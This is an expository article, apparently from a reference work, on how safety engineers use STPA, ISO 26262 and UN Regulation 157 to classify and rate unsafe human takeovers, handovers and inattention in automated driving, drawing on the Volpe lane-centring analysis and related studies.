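# Unsafe human control actions in automated systems: not watching, taking over late and returning control late

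## Who is in control, and when a human action counts as unsafe

Many automated systems do the work in the conditions their designers planned for and rely on a person to take control when those conditions end or something breaks. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and reaches roadworks where the old white lane markings are still visible beside the new yellow ones. The software follows the white lines, and the car heads for a row of cones without sounding an alarm. The driver has a few seconds to notice the problem, take the wheel and brake. After the roadworks, the driver may switch the automation back on.

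A driver in this position can grab the wheel too late, steer the wrong way, never react, or give control back at a bad moment. Safety engineers call these failures unsafe control actions. A control action is a command or intervention that a human or machine controller uses to change what the system does. It is unsafe if it leads to a hazard, which is a system state that leads to a loss, such as injury or death, when surrounding conditions are bad. Doing nothing also counts as an unsafe control action when the situation calls for action.

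The same vocabulary fits airline pilots, chemical plant operators and people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, traces what these jobs have in common to the spread of computer control since the 1970s. Operators now spend less time running a physical process directly and more time supervising the computers that run it, which is harder mental work. According to Leveson, they often do the wrong thing because they are confused about the system's state, and random slips account for a smaller share of errors than they used to.

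### Who watches, and who is the fallback

Under supervisory control, the automation does the task while a person watches and can intervene. Under shared control, the person and the automation each do part of the same task, at the same time or in turn. A driver who holds the wheel while a motor nudges it towards the middle of the lane is sharing control, whereas one who sits back and lets the car steer is supervising.

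Real operations mix the two. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) analysed a drone that the German Aerospace Center was developing. A safety pilot standing within sight of the aircraft flies it by remote control at launch and landing. In between, a remote pilot either sends speeds and attitude angles to the flight computer or just gives it waypoints to follow. Control therefore passes between two people and a computer during one flight. Some authors use the term "shared control" broadly enough to cover all of these arrangements. Monkhouse, in a thesis on hazard analysis for automated driving, applies it to everything from driver assistance to a highly automated vehicle.

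Automation in cars is usually described by the Level 0 to Level 5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Levels 2 to 4 specify who watches the road and who provides the fallback by acting when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver constantly watches the road. The driver is also the fallback and often has to take over without warning, as in the roadworks example. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, as long as the car stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. The person in the driving seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away but must be able to take control when the system sends a takeover request (UN vehicle rules call it a transition demand). At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback. If it reaches its limit,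 it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop or to some other low-risk state. Level 3 cars may also do this as a last resort when the user doesn't respond to a takeover request.

A vehicle's automation level describes what its designers intend, which can differ from what the person on board has to do. A Level 4 prototype usually carries a safety driver during testing, who has to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 vehicle.

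A person can sit in the driving seat without being in control. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, repeats four conditions that Leveson set for any successful controller: a goal, the means to act, a way to observe what the system is doing, and an adequate understanding of how it behaves. A Level 2 driver meets all four while looking at the road. A driver who looks at a phone can still brake, but stops observing immediately, and their understanding goes out of date within seconds. Level 3 automation removes the observation by design. When the system requests a takeover, the driver has to return their attention to the road and work out what is happening before steering or braking is likely to help. The time budget for this matters, and it runs from the request, or a visible trigger, to the moment when somebody must have control.

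### How engineers search for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these actions before they cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote its standard handbook. Older methods mostly look for parts that break, but STPA starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every part works to its specification. The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, even though no component had failed.

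In the first of the analysis's four steps, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard has to describe the whole system, for example a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it names one part, which narrows the search to one cause too early.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. In a partly automated car, the driver is above the automation, which is above the brakes and steering. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. They also list each controller's responsibilities. The arrows do not guarantee that commands are obeyed or that feedback arrives.

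In the third step the analysts take every command in the diagram and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for that to happen:

- The controller does not provide the action when the situation calls for it.
- The controller provides it in a situation where it does harm. This covers too much, too little and the wrong direction, such as braking too gently or steering towards the obstacle.
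- The controller provides the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas say the list provably covers every unsafe control action. The last step is to write loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. Scenarios also cover correct commands that have no effect, such as when a driver brakes in time but the brakes do not respond.

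An unsafe control action is written in five parts: who acts, which of the four types it is, which action, in what context, and which hazard it leads to. One from the roadworks example is "The driver does not take over when the car is steering towards cones [the car does not keep a safe distance from obstacles]." The context matters most, since taking the wheel is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and it must describe the actual conditions. "The driver does not take over, thinking the car has seen the cones" is wrong because it gives the driver's belief, which should be left for the loss scenarios. "The driver does not take over, resulting in a crash" is also wrong, because it gives the outcome instead of the circumstances.

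STPA is a worst-case method, so a takeover that comes too late for the conditions counts as unsafe even if traffic is light and nobody gets hurt. It also counts as unsafe if the car has emergency brakes that would probably have prevented a crash, because the brakes may not work either. Engineers who want to know how much each unsafe action matters have to add their own rating. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, found 98 unsafe control actions in a research vehicle. They then rated the resulting safety constraints as the car industry does, by severity, exposure and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avert harm).

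The 2018 handbook states that in all evaluations to date, STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more. Leveson is more guarded in her 2026 article, where she writes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's favourite method, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. The case for STPA here is only that it treats a person and a computer as the same kind of controller, so one list can hold the failures of both.

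### The four types applied to taking over and handing over

In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person. In a handover, it passes from a person to the automation or to another person. The examples below concern a car on a motorway and two hazards: the car comes too close to another vehicle, a person or an object (H1), or it leaves its lane (H2).

| Type | Take over | Hand over |
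|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Driver does not take the wheel when the car is steering towards cones (H1) | Driver does not switch the automation on when letting go of the wheel (H2) |
| Provided | Driver takes the wheel and steers back towards a stopped lorry while the automation is steering around it (H1) | Driver switches the automation on when snow covers the lane markings (H2) |
| Wrong timing or order | Driver takes the wheel too late to slow down for a closed lane (H1) | Drowsy driver switches the automation on only after the car has begun to drift (H2) |
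| Wrong duration | Driver steers past the first cones and lets go while the car is still in the roadworks (H1) | Driver stops steering before the automation has finished taking up the steering (H2) |

Some of these cells depend on how the analyst describes the action. The bottom row applies if "take over" means holding the wheel, which a driver can do for too long, but not if it means pressing a button, which has no duration. An analyst can therefore describe a person who keeps control when the automation would now do better as either taking over for too long or handing control over too late. Leveson and Thomas face the same choice with aircraft brakes and show that the analyst can find the problem either way. Calling it a late handover is more useful because it names what the person should have done.

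The failures in the two columns also differ in how easy they are to notice. A missed takeover tends to end in an incident that somebody investigates. An unwise handover, such as switching the automation on in snow, may go unnoticed for many kilometres. If the car later leaves its lane, the event looks like a missed takeover, and an investigator who starts from the last few seconds can easily overlook the earlier handover.

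### Where "not watching" belongs

Not watching matches none of the four types of unsafe control action, because all four describe commands and watching changes nothing in the car. Watching is how the driver takes in feedback, which the control structure shows as an upward arrow. Leveson and Thomas use "operator is distracted" as an example of a common beginner's mistake, which is to list a possible cause of a hazard as a hazard.

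Analysts can properly record a failure to watch in either the list of responsibilities or the loss scenario. In the handbook's main example, a flight crew must monitor the automatic brakes and brake by hand if they malfunction, so a crew that does not monitor has failed in its duty whatever happens afterwards. For loss scenarios, the handbook's catalogue of causes includes a controller who receives correct feedback and ignores it, perhaps because of another task. If the failure to watch is recorded there, the unsafe control action is not taking over, and not watching explains why the controller did not take over.

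A Level 2 driver who reads messages for ten minutes while nothing goes wrong has neglected a responsibility throughout, but has not omitted a takeover, because no fallback trigger occurred. A fallback trigger is any event or condition that calls for fallback, whether or not the system announces it. When comparing crashes, it is better to classify the missing or late takeover by its type and record the inattention as its cause. A regulator or an employer will care more about the neglected responsibility, since they want to stop the driver reading before a trigger occurs. Misclassifying the inattention does limited damage. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will still find the same scenarios in the last step, when looking for causes.

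The term "not watching" may also cover two different situations. Harrington separates cases in which a person had correct information but still acted unsafely from cases in which the information was inadequate. For example, one driver might be looking at a phone while the dashboard correctly shows that the automation has switched off, and another might be looking at a dashboard that still shows it as active. Neither takes over, but a better display would help only the second driver.

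### Whose request was late

The phrase "late takeover request" usually means that the machine alerted the person too late. It can also mean that the person was late in asking the machine for control, which is possible wherever an operator has to press a button or send a command before the automation releases control. In both cases the person gets control too late, and a short incident summary may not make clear which one happened.

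The written form removes the doubt because it begins with the controller. "The automated driving system sends the takeover request too late when its lane is about to end" describes a failure by the machine, while "The remote operator requests control too late when the vehicle is approaching a closed lane" describes a failure by the person. Analysts reverse each unsafe control action to get a safety requirement. The first requirement here obliges the manufacturer to give the driver enough warning, and regulators have rules on the timing. The second obliges the operator to request control sooner, and perhaps the employer to make sure that the operator can see the closed lane.

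An analyst also has to decide whether the machine's request is a control action. Leveson and Thomas tie control to authority and to responsibility for a goal, so setting off a reaction is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency gets an immediate response from air traffic control but does not control it. By this test, a request from the automation to the driver who supervises it is feedback, and its lateness is a cause of the late takeover. Level 3 is less clear, because the driver has stopped supervising but has a duty to respond when the request comes, which makes the request look rather like a command. An analyst can defend either choice, but it would be a mistake to list the machine's delay among the human's actions.

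### How a person comes to act unsafely

Users find the last step of STPA, the search for causes, the hardest. Oscarsson and colleagues called the rest of the method well structured, but said their search for causes was like a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more. The search is especially open-ended when it concerns human behaviour. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, France proposed an extension to STPA that gives this search some order. She wanted to help engineers understand why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to the person at the time.

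The extension divides the human controller into three parts, and Stoll quotes the question for each: how the person chose what to do, what the person knew or believed about the system, and how the person came to have those beliefs. Beliefs fall into three groups: those about the state of the automation, including whether it is on; those about how it behaves; and those about the surroundings.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of General Motors and MIT, describes a car that is parking itself when the computer does not react to an obstacle and the driver does not brake. The driver may believe that the parking assist is on when it has switched itself off. This is mode confusion, a false belief about whether the automation is on or what it is doing. The driver may also know that the parking assist is on and expect it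 to brake, may not have seen the obstacle, or may have seen it without realising that it is in the car's path.

Each false belief then needs an explanation of how the driver came to hold it. If the assist switched itself off, the driver may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed some change without understanding it. Being unsure also differs from being wrongly sure, because a driver who knows that there may be a pedestrian behind the car will probably check, whereas one who is sure that nobody is there will not.

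In the most instructive variant, the driver knows that the assist is on, that it has not reacted and that there is an obstacle in the way, but still does not brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the assist is on, may be trying to switch the assist off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act. Paying more attention would not fix any of these problems, and a camera that checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road would not detect them.

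The project also compared four versions of the parking assist. The simplest only steered, the next also braked, the third also changed gear and accelerated, and the most automated, at Level 3, also detected and responded to objects. As the computer took on more work, its unsafe control actions rose from 5 to 13 and then to 28, where they stayed. The driver's fell only slightly, from 42 to 41 and then 38, before rising to 44 in the Level 3 version. Of those 44, 32 carried over from the previous version and 12 were new. These are counts of possible failures and don't measure how often each would occur. They also depend on how finely the analysts divided one failure from another. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a driver with less to do has fewer ways to go wrong.

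Others have since applied the extension. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to the pilots' control of pitch in the Air France 447 accident. Stoll made one table of everything the drone's safety pilot might believe about the aircraft and went through it for each unsafe control action. This partly answers the complaint about brainstorming, although someone still has to think of what belongs in the table. Harrington's thesis applies the approach to the managers and regulators above the operator.

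*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a paper from the University of Warwick, derives tests from the beliefs. In its example, the safety driver of a Level 4 prototype brakes too late when the vehicle is close to a roundabout, its speed is unsafe and the automated driving system is off. The driver might believe that the system is on, that it will slow the vehicle down, or that the roundabout is still far away. The driver may believe this because they relied on a status display that was slow to update. Engineers can then delay the display during a test and see whether the driver makes the error. The test can show that the explanation is wrong, which is an advantage over reasoning about inattention in general.

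### Why the method avoids the term "human error"

Traditional safety assessment in aviation treats the operator somewhat like a component and assigns a failure rate to the human task. Stoll objects that this rate depends on the working environment, the workload and the difficulty of the task. If so, a failure rate for "driver fails to take over" applies only to a particular car, display and time to take over, and it no longer holds if the display changes.

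Calling an action an "error" also tends to end an inquiry early. "Unsafe control action" makes it just as clear that the action was unsafe, but leaves the reasons open. Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. While restarting a reactor, the operators added heat when it was already too hot, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. Most accident reports, she writes, would label this a failure and stop there. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant, and they thought alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the two substances in the reactor could not react with each other.

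A court may hold a person to the human responsibilities in the control structure, as one did with the test operator in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Analysts use STPA to find something that a designer can change, not to settle who deserves blame. Thomas (2018) illustrates this with a gear shifter that US regulators criticised for poor feedback to the driver, "increasing the potential for unintended gear selection". The Audi A8 has a similar shifter, but its software sets the parking brake if the driver gets out, so the car stays still even if the driver makes the same mistake and leaves it in the wrong gear.

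## Lane centring: failure to resume steering as a hazard

A lane-centring system steers continuously to keep a car on a chosen path within its lane. Lane-keeping assistance steers only when the car nears a lane line, and lane departure warning only alerts the driver. When lane centring is combined with adaptive cruise control, the driver can hand over steering, accelerating and braking together. If lane centring then switches off on a bend, the car will leave its lane unless the driver steers.

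In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed a generic lane centring system for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The Volpe Center, a government transport research institute, ran the project from July 2015 to October 2016. Although Green and colleagues and Oscarsson and colleagues had already published STPA studies of driving functions in 2016, the Volpe analysis is still an early public example. It is also unusually open, because its appendices print the tables behind the unsafe control actions and the risk ratings, so readers can check individual cells, some of which do not hold up well.

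The team had little field evidence because US crash databases had no code for crashes that might stem from lane-keeping or lane-centring failures, and a search of owners' complaints found only 12 relevant ones. The results are therefore engineering judgements about a typical design.

### The driver as a controller

In the control structure, the driver can switch the system on or off with a button. Braking, indicating or steering sharply may also suspend it, depending on the manufacturer. The lane-centring module compares the car's position with the path it has calculated and sends commands to the power steering. In some designs it can also turn the car by braking the wheels on one side or sending them more power.

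The module gets feedback from lane cameras and motion sensors, and the driver gets it from displays, chimes and vibrations. Other sensors monitor the driver, who is therefore both a controller of the system and something it measures. These sensors may measure the force of the hands on the steering wheel or include a camera pointed at the driver's face.

Becker and colleagues gave the module and the driver three control actions each. For each action, they chose context variables, the conditions that might make it safe or unsafe.

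| Controller | Control action | Context variables | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | Adjust the car's sideways position | Towards or away from the intended path; requests from other vehicle systems | 11 |
| Module | Engage | Driver's request; other systems' requests; whether the driver is attentive | 6 |
| Module | Disengage or suspend | Same as for engaging | 10 |
| Driver | Press the switch to engage | Whether the system is on | 9 |
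| Driver | Press the switch to disengage | Whether the system is on | 9 |
| Driver | Resume steering | Whether the system is on | 3 |

To find the unsafe control actions, the analysts checked each combination of conditions against the four standard types and two additional ones, an action with the wrong intensity and a correct command that is badly executed. They then merged overlapping results with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical statements. For example, four rows of the table became the single statement that disengaging is hazardous whenever the driver is inattentive, whatever the driver or the other systems have requested.

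The result was 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them the driver's. That total is a poor guide to where the danger lies. Eighteen of the 21 concern a switch, including pressing it too hard and holding it too long. Only three concern steering after the system has switched off, when the driver must keep the car on the road.

The driver's actions also have only one context variable, which is too few for the engage and disengage switches. In its appendices, NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) lists it as unsafe for the driver not to press the engage switch when the system is off, which, read literally, covers everyone who steers by hand. It also lists it as unsafe not to press the disengage switch when the system is on, which covers everyone who uses the system normally. The first statement needs the added condition that nobody is steering, and the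 second needs the condition that the driver needs control back.

### Three ways to fail to resume steering

Resuming steering does not have this problem, because somebody must steer once the system is off. The appendices give three unsafe control actions for it:

- The driver does not resume steering when the system is off.
- The driver resumes steering when the system is off, but does so too late.
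- The driver correctly decides to resume steering, but the action goes wrong in the execution.

All three lead to a hazard that the analysts called "Absence of Lateral Control Input", meaning that neither the driver nor the car is controlling the car's sideways position. "Too late" is undefined because the context omits the speed, the curve of the road and the time budget. An engineer could not derive a minimum warning time from this statement alone.

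The analysts marked duration, intensity and acting too soon as not applicable, as if resuming steering were like pressing a button. But a startled driver can turn the wheel too far, which would have to be classed as bad execution. A driver can also take the wheel and let go again, and the table has no obvious place for that.

A more serious gap concerns the driver who should take over while the system is still on. NHTSA rates taking the wheel in that situation as not hazardous and leaves the cell for not taking it blank. Becker and colleagues explain that they focused on the transition after the system disengages. The three statements therefore omit the driver whose system steers the car towards a row of cones without sounding an alarm or disengaging. The closest match is the failure to press the disengage switch, whose wording is too broad, as described above.

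The main text gives an example statement for resuming steering control, but it describes the module's action rather than the driver's: the lane-centring system disengages or suspends operation when the driver is not engaged in the driving task. An analyst also needs a statement for the driver's subsequent failure to resume steering, because the two statements lead to different requirements. The first restricts when the module may disengage, and the second concerns how the driver learns that it has disengaged.

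The example also shows that a feature meant to stop misuse can itself produce the hazard. Becker and colleagues assumed that Level 1 and Level 2 systems switch themselves off when the driver stops paying attention, as products on the market did. One owner's manual described an alert and disengagement within five seconds. But an inattentive driver is the one least able to steer, and they acknowledge that the automatic disengagement could leave nobody in control.

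The search for causes found 55 causal factors for the driver's failures to resume steering, out of 1,005 in the whole analysis. About three in five of the 1,005 are disturbances from outside or from neighbouring components, such as electromagnetic interference, vibration and heat. Even the causes listed for the link between the display and the driver are physical: glare, frost, a bumpy road, or an object in front of the screen. The guidewords used in the search were written for electronic control systems. They are good for finding reasons why a message might not reach the driver, but much weaker for finding reasons why a driver who has seen it might misunderstand it. France's extension to STPA and the University of Warwick's framework both start from the driver's beliefs and so cover what this search leaves out.

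### What feeds an improper transition

The team also ran a HAZOP study, in which analysts list a system's functions and apply phrases such as "less than intended" to each one to find ways it could go wrong. The team found 153 possible malfunctions across 24 functions, and 113 of these malfunctions could lead to at least one vehicle-level hazard.

The analysts then merged the hazards from the two methods into five. "Absence of Lateral Control Input" became part of "Improper Transition of Control Between the Driver and ALC System" (ALC is automated lane centring). The appendices call the same hazard "Improper Transition of Control Back to Driver". It covers a transition time that is too short, a system that does not release control on request, and a driver who is confused about who is responsible for steering.

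The merged hazard, improper transition, fits STPA less well than the absence of any steering control. A hazard in STPA should be a state of the whole vehicle, and an improper transition is an event that may or may not leave the vehicle in that state of having no steering control. But the broader label also covers the opposite problem, in which the driver wants control and the system keeps it.

The HAZOP tables show what can lead to this hazard. The ratings below are NHTSA's.

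| Function | Rated as leading to an improper transition | Rated not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the driver's attention | No monitoring; monitoring too seldom or intermittently; reporting the same state all the time | Monitoring more often than intended |
| Switch off if the driver is inattentive | Switching off while the driver is not engaged in driving | Not switching off, provided the alerts are correct |
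| Alert the driver when disengaging or faulty | No alert; too little lead time or urgency; an alert too faint to notice; a false alert | More lead time than the driver needs; an alert stuck on |

Without driver monitoring, the system may hand steering to a driver who is not ready, or may never prompt the driver to look up, although the loss of monitoring does not itself take the car out of its lane. A sensor that always reports an attentive driver is worse in one respect than one that has plainly stopped working, because the module gets no indication that the sensor has failed.

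In the second row, switching off while the driver is inattentive is both the function's purpose and one of its listed malfunctions. Continuing to steer while alerting the driver is rated not hazardous. The HAZOP study and STPA use different methods, but both give reason to doubt the automatic switch-off. Neither establishes how long the car should keep steering if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts.

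Too little lead time is listed as a hazard in the table, but too much is not. This is reasonable for steering, since the system still has control during the extra seconds, but it ignores what the driver might do in that time. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may look away again, and a very early alert is at first hard to tell from a false one, which is listed as a hazard.

The rating for an alert that is stuck on is harder to defend. Such an alert would also be active when the system was working normally, and the table rates that false alert as hazardous. Becker and colleagues say that the list of malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on the analysts' judgement and interpretation of the guidewords.

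### From hazard to integrity level

STPA does not rank hazards, so the team used ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. The standard gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Hazards below A are rated "quality management" (QM) and need only ordinary quality procedures.

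The level depends on three judgements about a particular driving situation. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 for barely credible situations to E4 for common ones. Controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 ("simply controllable") and C2 ("normally controllable") to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

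The standard uses a lookup table, but when none of the three classes is zero, the result depends only on the sum of their numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

If an improper transition of control happens on an interstate highway at 100 to 130 km/h, while the driver is not changing lanes or making any other manoeuvre, the likely crash is an impact with a solid object beside the road.

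1. Driving like this is common, taking up more than a tenth of operating time, so exposure is E4.
2. An impact at that speed could kill, so severity is S3.
3. In a Level 2 car whose design keeps the driver engaged, the driver can easily correct the steering, so controllability is C1. The total is 8, and the hazard gets ASIL B.
4. In a Level 3 car the driver may be looking elsewhere and may not respond in time, so controllability is C3. The total is 10, and the hazard gets ASIL D.

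The road, the speed and the possible injuries are the same in both cars, so the difference between B and D comes entirely from a judgement about the driver.

Becker and colleagues added another category for Level 2 cars whose design does not ensure that the driver stays engaged. Reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems had persuaded them that it was not safe to assume an immediate takeover. They cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane departure warning, and others in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in 10 seconds. NHTSA gives this category the same values as Level 3.

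| Situation on the interstate at 100 to 130 km/h | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | E4, S3, C1: ASIL B | E4, S3, C3: ASIL D | E4, S3, C3: ASIL D |
| Driver making a manoeuvre | E2, S3, C2: ASIL A | E2, S3, C2: ASIL A | E2, S3, C2: ASIL A |

The bottom row looks odd at first because a manoeuvre makes the transition harder to control for the engaged driver but easier for the disengaged one. The difference between the columns probably disappears because anyone changing lanes or swerving is already involved in driving. The rating therefore depends much more on what the driver is doing than on the name of the automation level.

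ISO 26262 requires each hazard to take its worst rating across all situations. The team considered 48 situations and rated the improper transition ASIL B for Level 1 and for Level 2 with an engaged driver. The rating was ASIL D for Level 2 with a disengaged driver and for Level 3. It was also ASIL D for Levels 4 and 5, but only if someone on board could take control.

The higher rating affects the design. If the driver is engaged, the system may be able to return control immediately after a fault. If the driver is disengaged, or the system is Level 3, it has to give suitable notice first, so something must keep steering in the meantime. Becker and colleagues suggest a second means of turning the car, such as braking the wheels on one side, and a path calculated in advance that the car can follow until the driver is ready. They consider a simpler design that shuts down after a fault, with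 no backup, generally suitable for an engaged Level 2 driver, but they would want a detailed analysis before using it in the other two cases.

The B rating also depends on the equipment that keeps the driver engaged. If the attention monitoring fails, a driver can move into the category in which the same transition is rated D. A manufacturer that relies on the lower rating therefore has to assess how dependable the monitoring is.

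### Foreseeable misuse and ISO 21448

The Volpe team included driver misuse, such as looking at a phone, in its analysis through the controllability rating, even though misuse is not an electronic fault. It excluded perception failures that were not caused by an electronic fault, so the analysis leaves out the roadworks case, in which a camera works to specification but follows the wrong lane markings.

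The International Organization for Standardization addressed this gap in a 2019 specification on the "safety of the intended functionality", and in a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function is badly specified or not capable enough. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate tampering. Misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town. It can also contribute indirectly by making dangerous behaviour harder to control, as when a Level 2 driver stops watching the road. The change from C1 to C3 in the Volpe ratings reflects this second effect.

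ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to identify such misuse in advance and reduce the risk from it, so a warning in the owner's manual is not enough on its own. In 2020 the Volpe Center published a follow-up for NHTSA that applied this approach to lane centring and lane changing in a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur".

The way of rating risk stayed the same when the scope changed. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) point out in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that the 2019 specification begins with a search for triggering events, based on prior knowledge and field data, and then proposes the ISO 26262 risk scheme. The analyst still has to imagine the hazards and estimate how well a driver would cope with them.

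### Does controllability assume an attentive driver?

Monkhouse and colleagues object to that last estimate. Controllability came into car safety with guidelines for embedded software that the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British consortium, developed in the 1990s. The driver was then always part of the control loop, so engineers could assume that the driver was aware of the situation. The Vienna Convention on road traffic supported this assumption by requiring every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times.

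On this basis a manufacturer may count the driver's ability to prevent a crash when classifying a hazard, much as aircraft hazard classes allow for a pilot's response. Automation weakens the case for doing so. Monkhouse and colleagues cite human factors research suggesting that automation can affect whether drivers recognise hazards, react to them, re-engage properly and stay aware of their surroundings.

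The engineer Mica Endsley's model divides awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up at an alert may reach the first level quickly and still not realise that the lane is about to end. Monitoring equipment that detects hands on the wheel does not measure any of these levels.

The objection also applies to the usual remedy for a fault. In older embedded systems, the best response was often to disable the faulty function until somebody repaired it. This is safe if the driver is already driving and only loses some help, but disabling lane centring requires the driver to take over steering.

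The Volpe team had answered part of this objection two years earlier. They split Level 2 into engaged and disengaged drivers instead of treating the automation level as proof of attention, which shows that engineers can use ISO 26262 without assuming an attentive driver. They also adopted C3 for Levels 4 and 5, because the standard gave no clear guidance on controllability at those levels and some vehicles might have no steering wheel. However, their appendices still give C0 to some Level 4 situations in which the driver is making a manoeuvre.

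However, the ratings no longer distinguish between hazards, because all five lane-centring hazards are rated D with a disengaged Level 2 driver and at every higher level of automation. This is cautious, but it does not help an engineer decide whether a longer warning, a better display or a second steering motor would reduce the risk most.

Analysts who combine STPA with the standard risk assessment still face the difficulty of choosing a controllability class. The Volpe team rated the merged hazards, whereas Oscarsson and colleagues rated the safety constraints they derived from the unsafe control actions. Rating the constraints gives finer detail, since a late takeover and a missing one can receive separate scores. Monkhouse and colleagues report that choosing the class tends to involve "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability" and large spreadsheets of assumptions.

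They propose modelling driving as a task that the person and the machine perform jointly, so that analysts can look for hazards in how the two share it. They concede that analysts need an accompanying method to use the model effectively, and Monkhouse's work on shared control develops one. Until such a method can predict how a particular driver will respond, the most defensible C1 rating is one that a manufacturer has tested with drivers who were using the automation.

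## Automated lane keeping: takeover requests that come late or go unanswered

The lane-centring system in the Volpe analysis steers while the driver watches the road. An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) also monitors the road, which makes it Level 3. The driver may look at something else while the system keeps the car in its lane, follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance and brakes for obstacles. When the system cannot handle a situation, it has to ask the driver to take over. A driver who has been reading for ten minutes depends almost entirely on this takeover request to know when to take over.

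The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the technical rules for approving car models with automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The original rules took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues write in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that the higher limit applies only to systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

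### How the car asks for the driver back

The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. The system knows about a planned event beforehand, such as the end of the motorway. An unplanned event is "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening". Examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, a missing lane marking and a load that has fallen off a lorry. The system has to request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event. It also checks itself continuously for faults.

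The driver's behaviour can also trigger a request. The system has to monitor whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and where the driver is looking. If the driver seems unavailable, the system first gives alerts to restore their attention. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) explains that a driver who does not respond to those alerts gets a takeover request. Some requests therefore go to a person who has already ignored several warnings or fallen asleep.

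The request can use light, sound and vibration, and the car may slow down to give the driver more time. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off when the request is issued, as UNECE notes in the introduction to an earlier version of the rules. This does not stop a film playing on the driver's own phone.

Manufacturers have made takeover requests hard to miss. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compares the three Level 3 systems then on sale. In a Mercedes-Benz, a message appears on both displays, red lights come on in the steering wheel, the seat belt tightens and a chime sounds. Honda's indicator lights turn orange and blink, and there is no published time limit for the driver's response. Some manufacturers have since paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware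 and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

A driver who looks up still has to switch the system off or override it with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel to take over. Designers must decide how hard the driver has to press or steer. A low threshold leads to unintended takeovers. Monkhouse's lane-keeping analysis includes a driver who fidgets and accidentally presses the accelerator, so she proposes filtering out small pedal movements. But a high threshold can block a takeover that the driver urgently needs. In her separate analysis of lane centring, a driver steers around an obstacle too gently to cancel the automation, and the car hits the obstacle.

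If nobody takes over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. The driver can end the manoeuvre by switching the system off before the car stops.

### Ten seconds as a distance

The regulation requires at least 10 seconds for the transition, according to Hua and colleagues. In 10 seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h.

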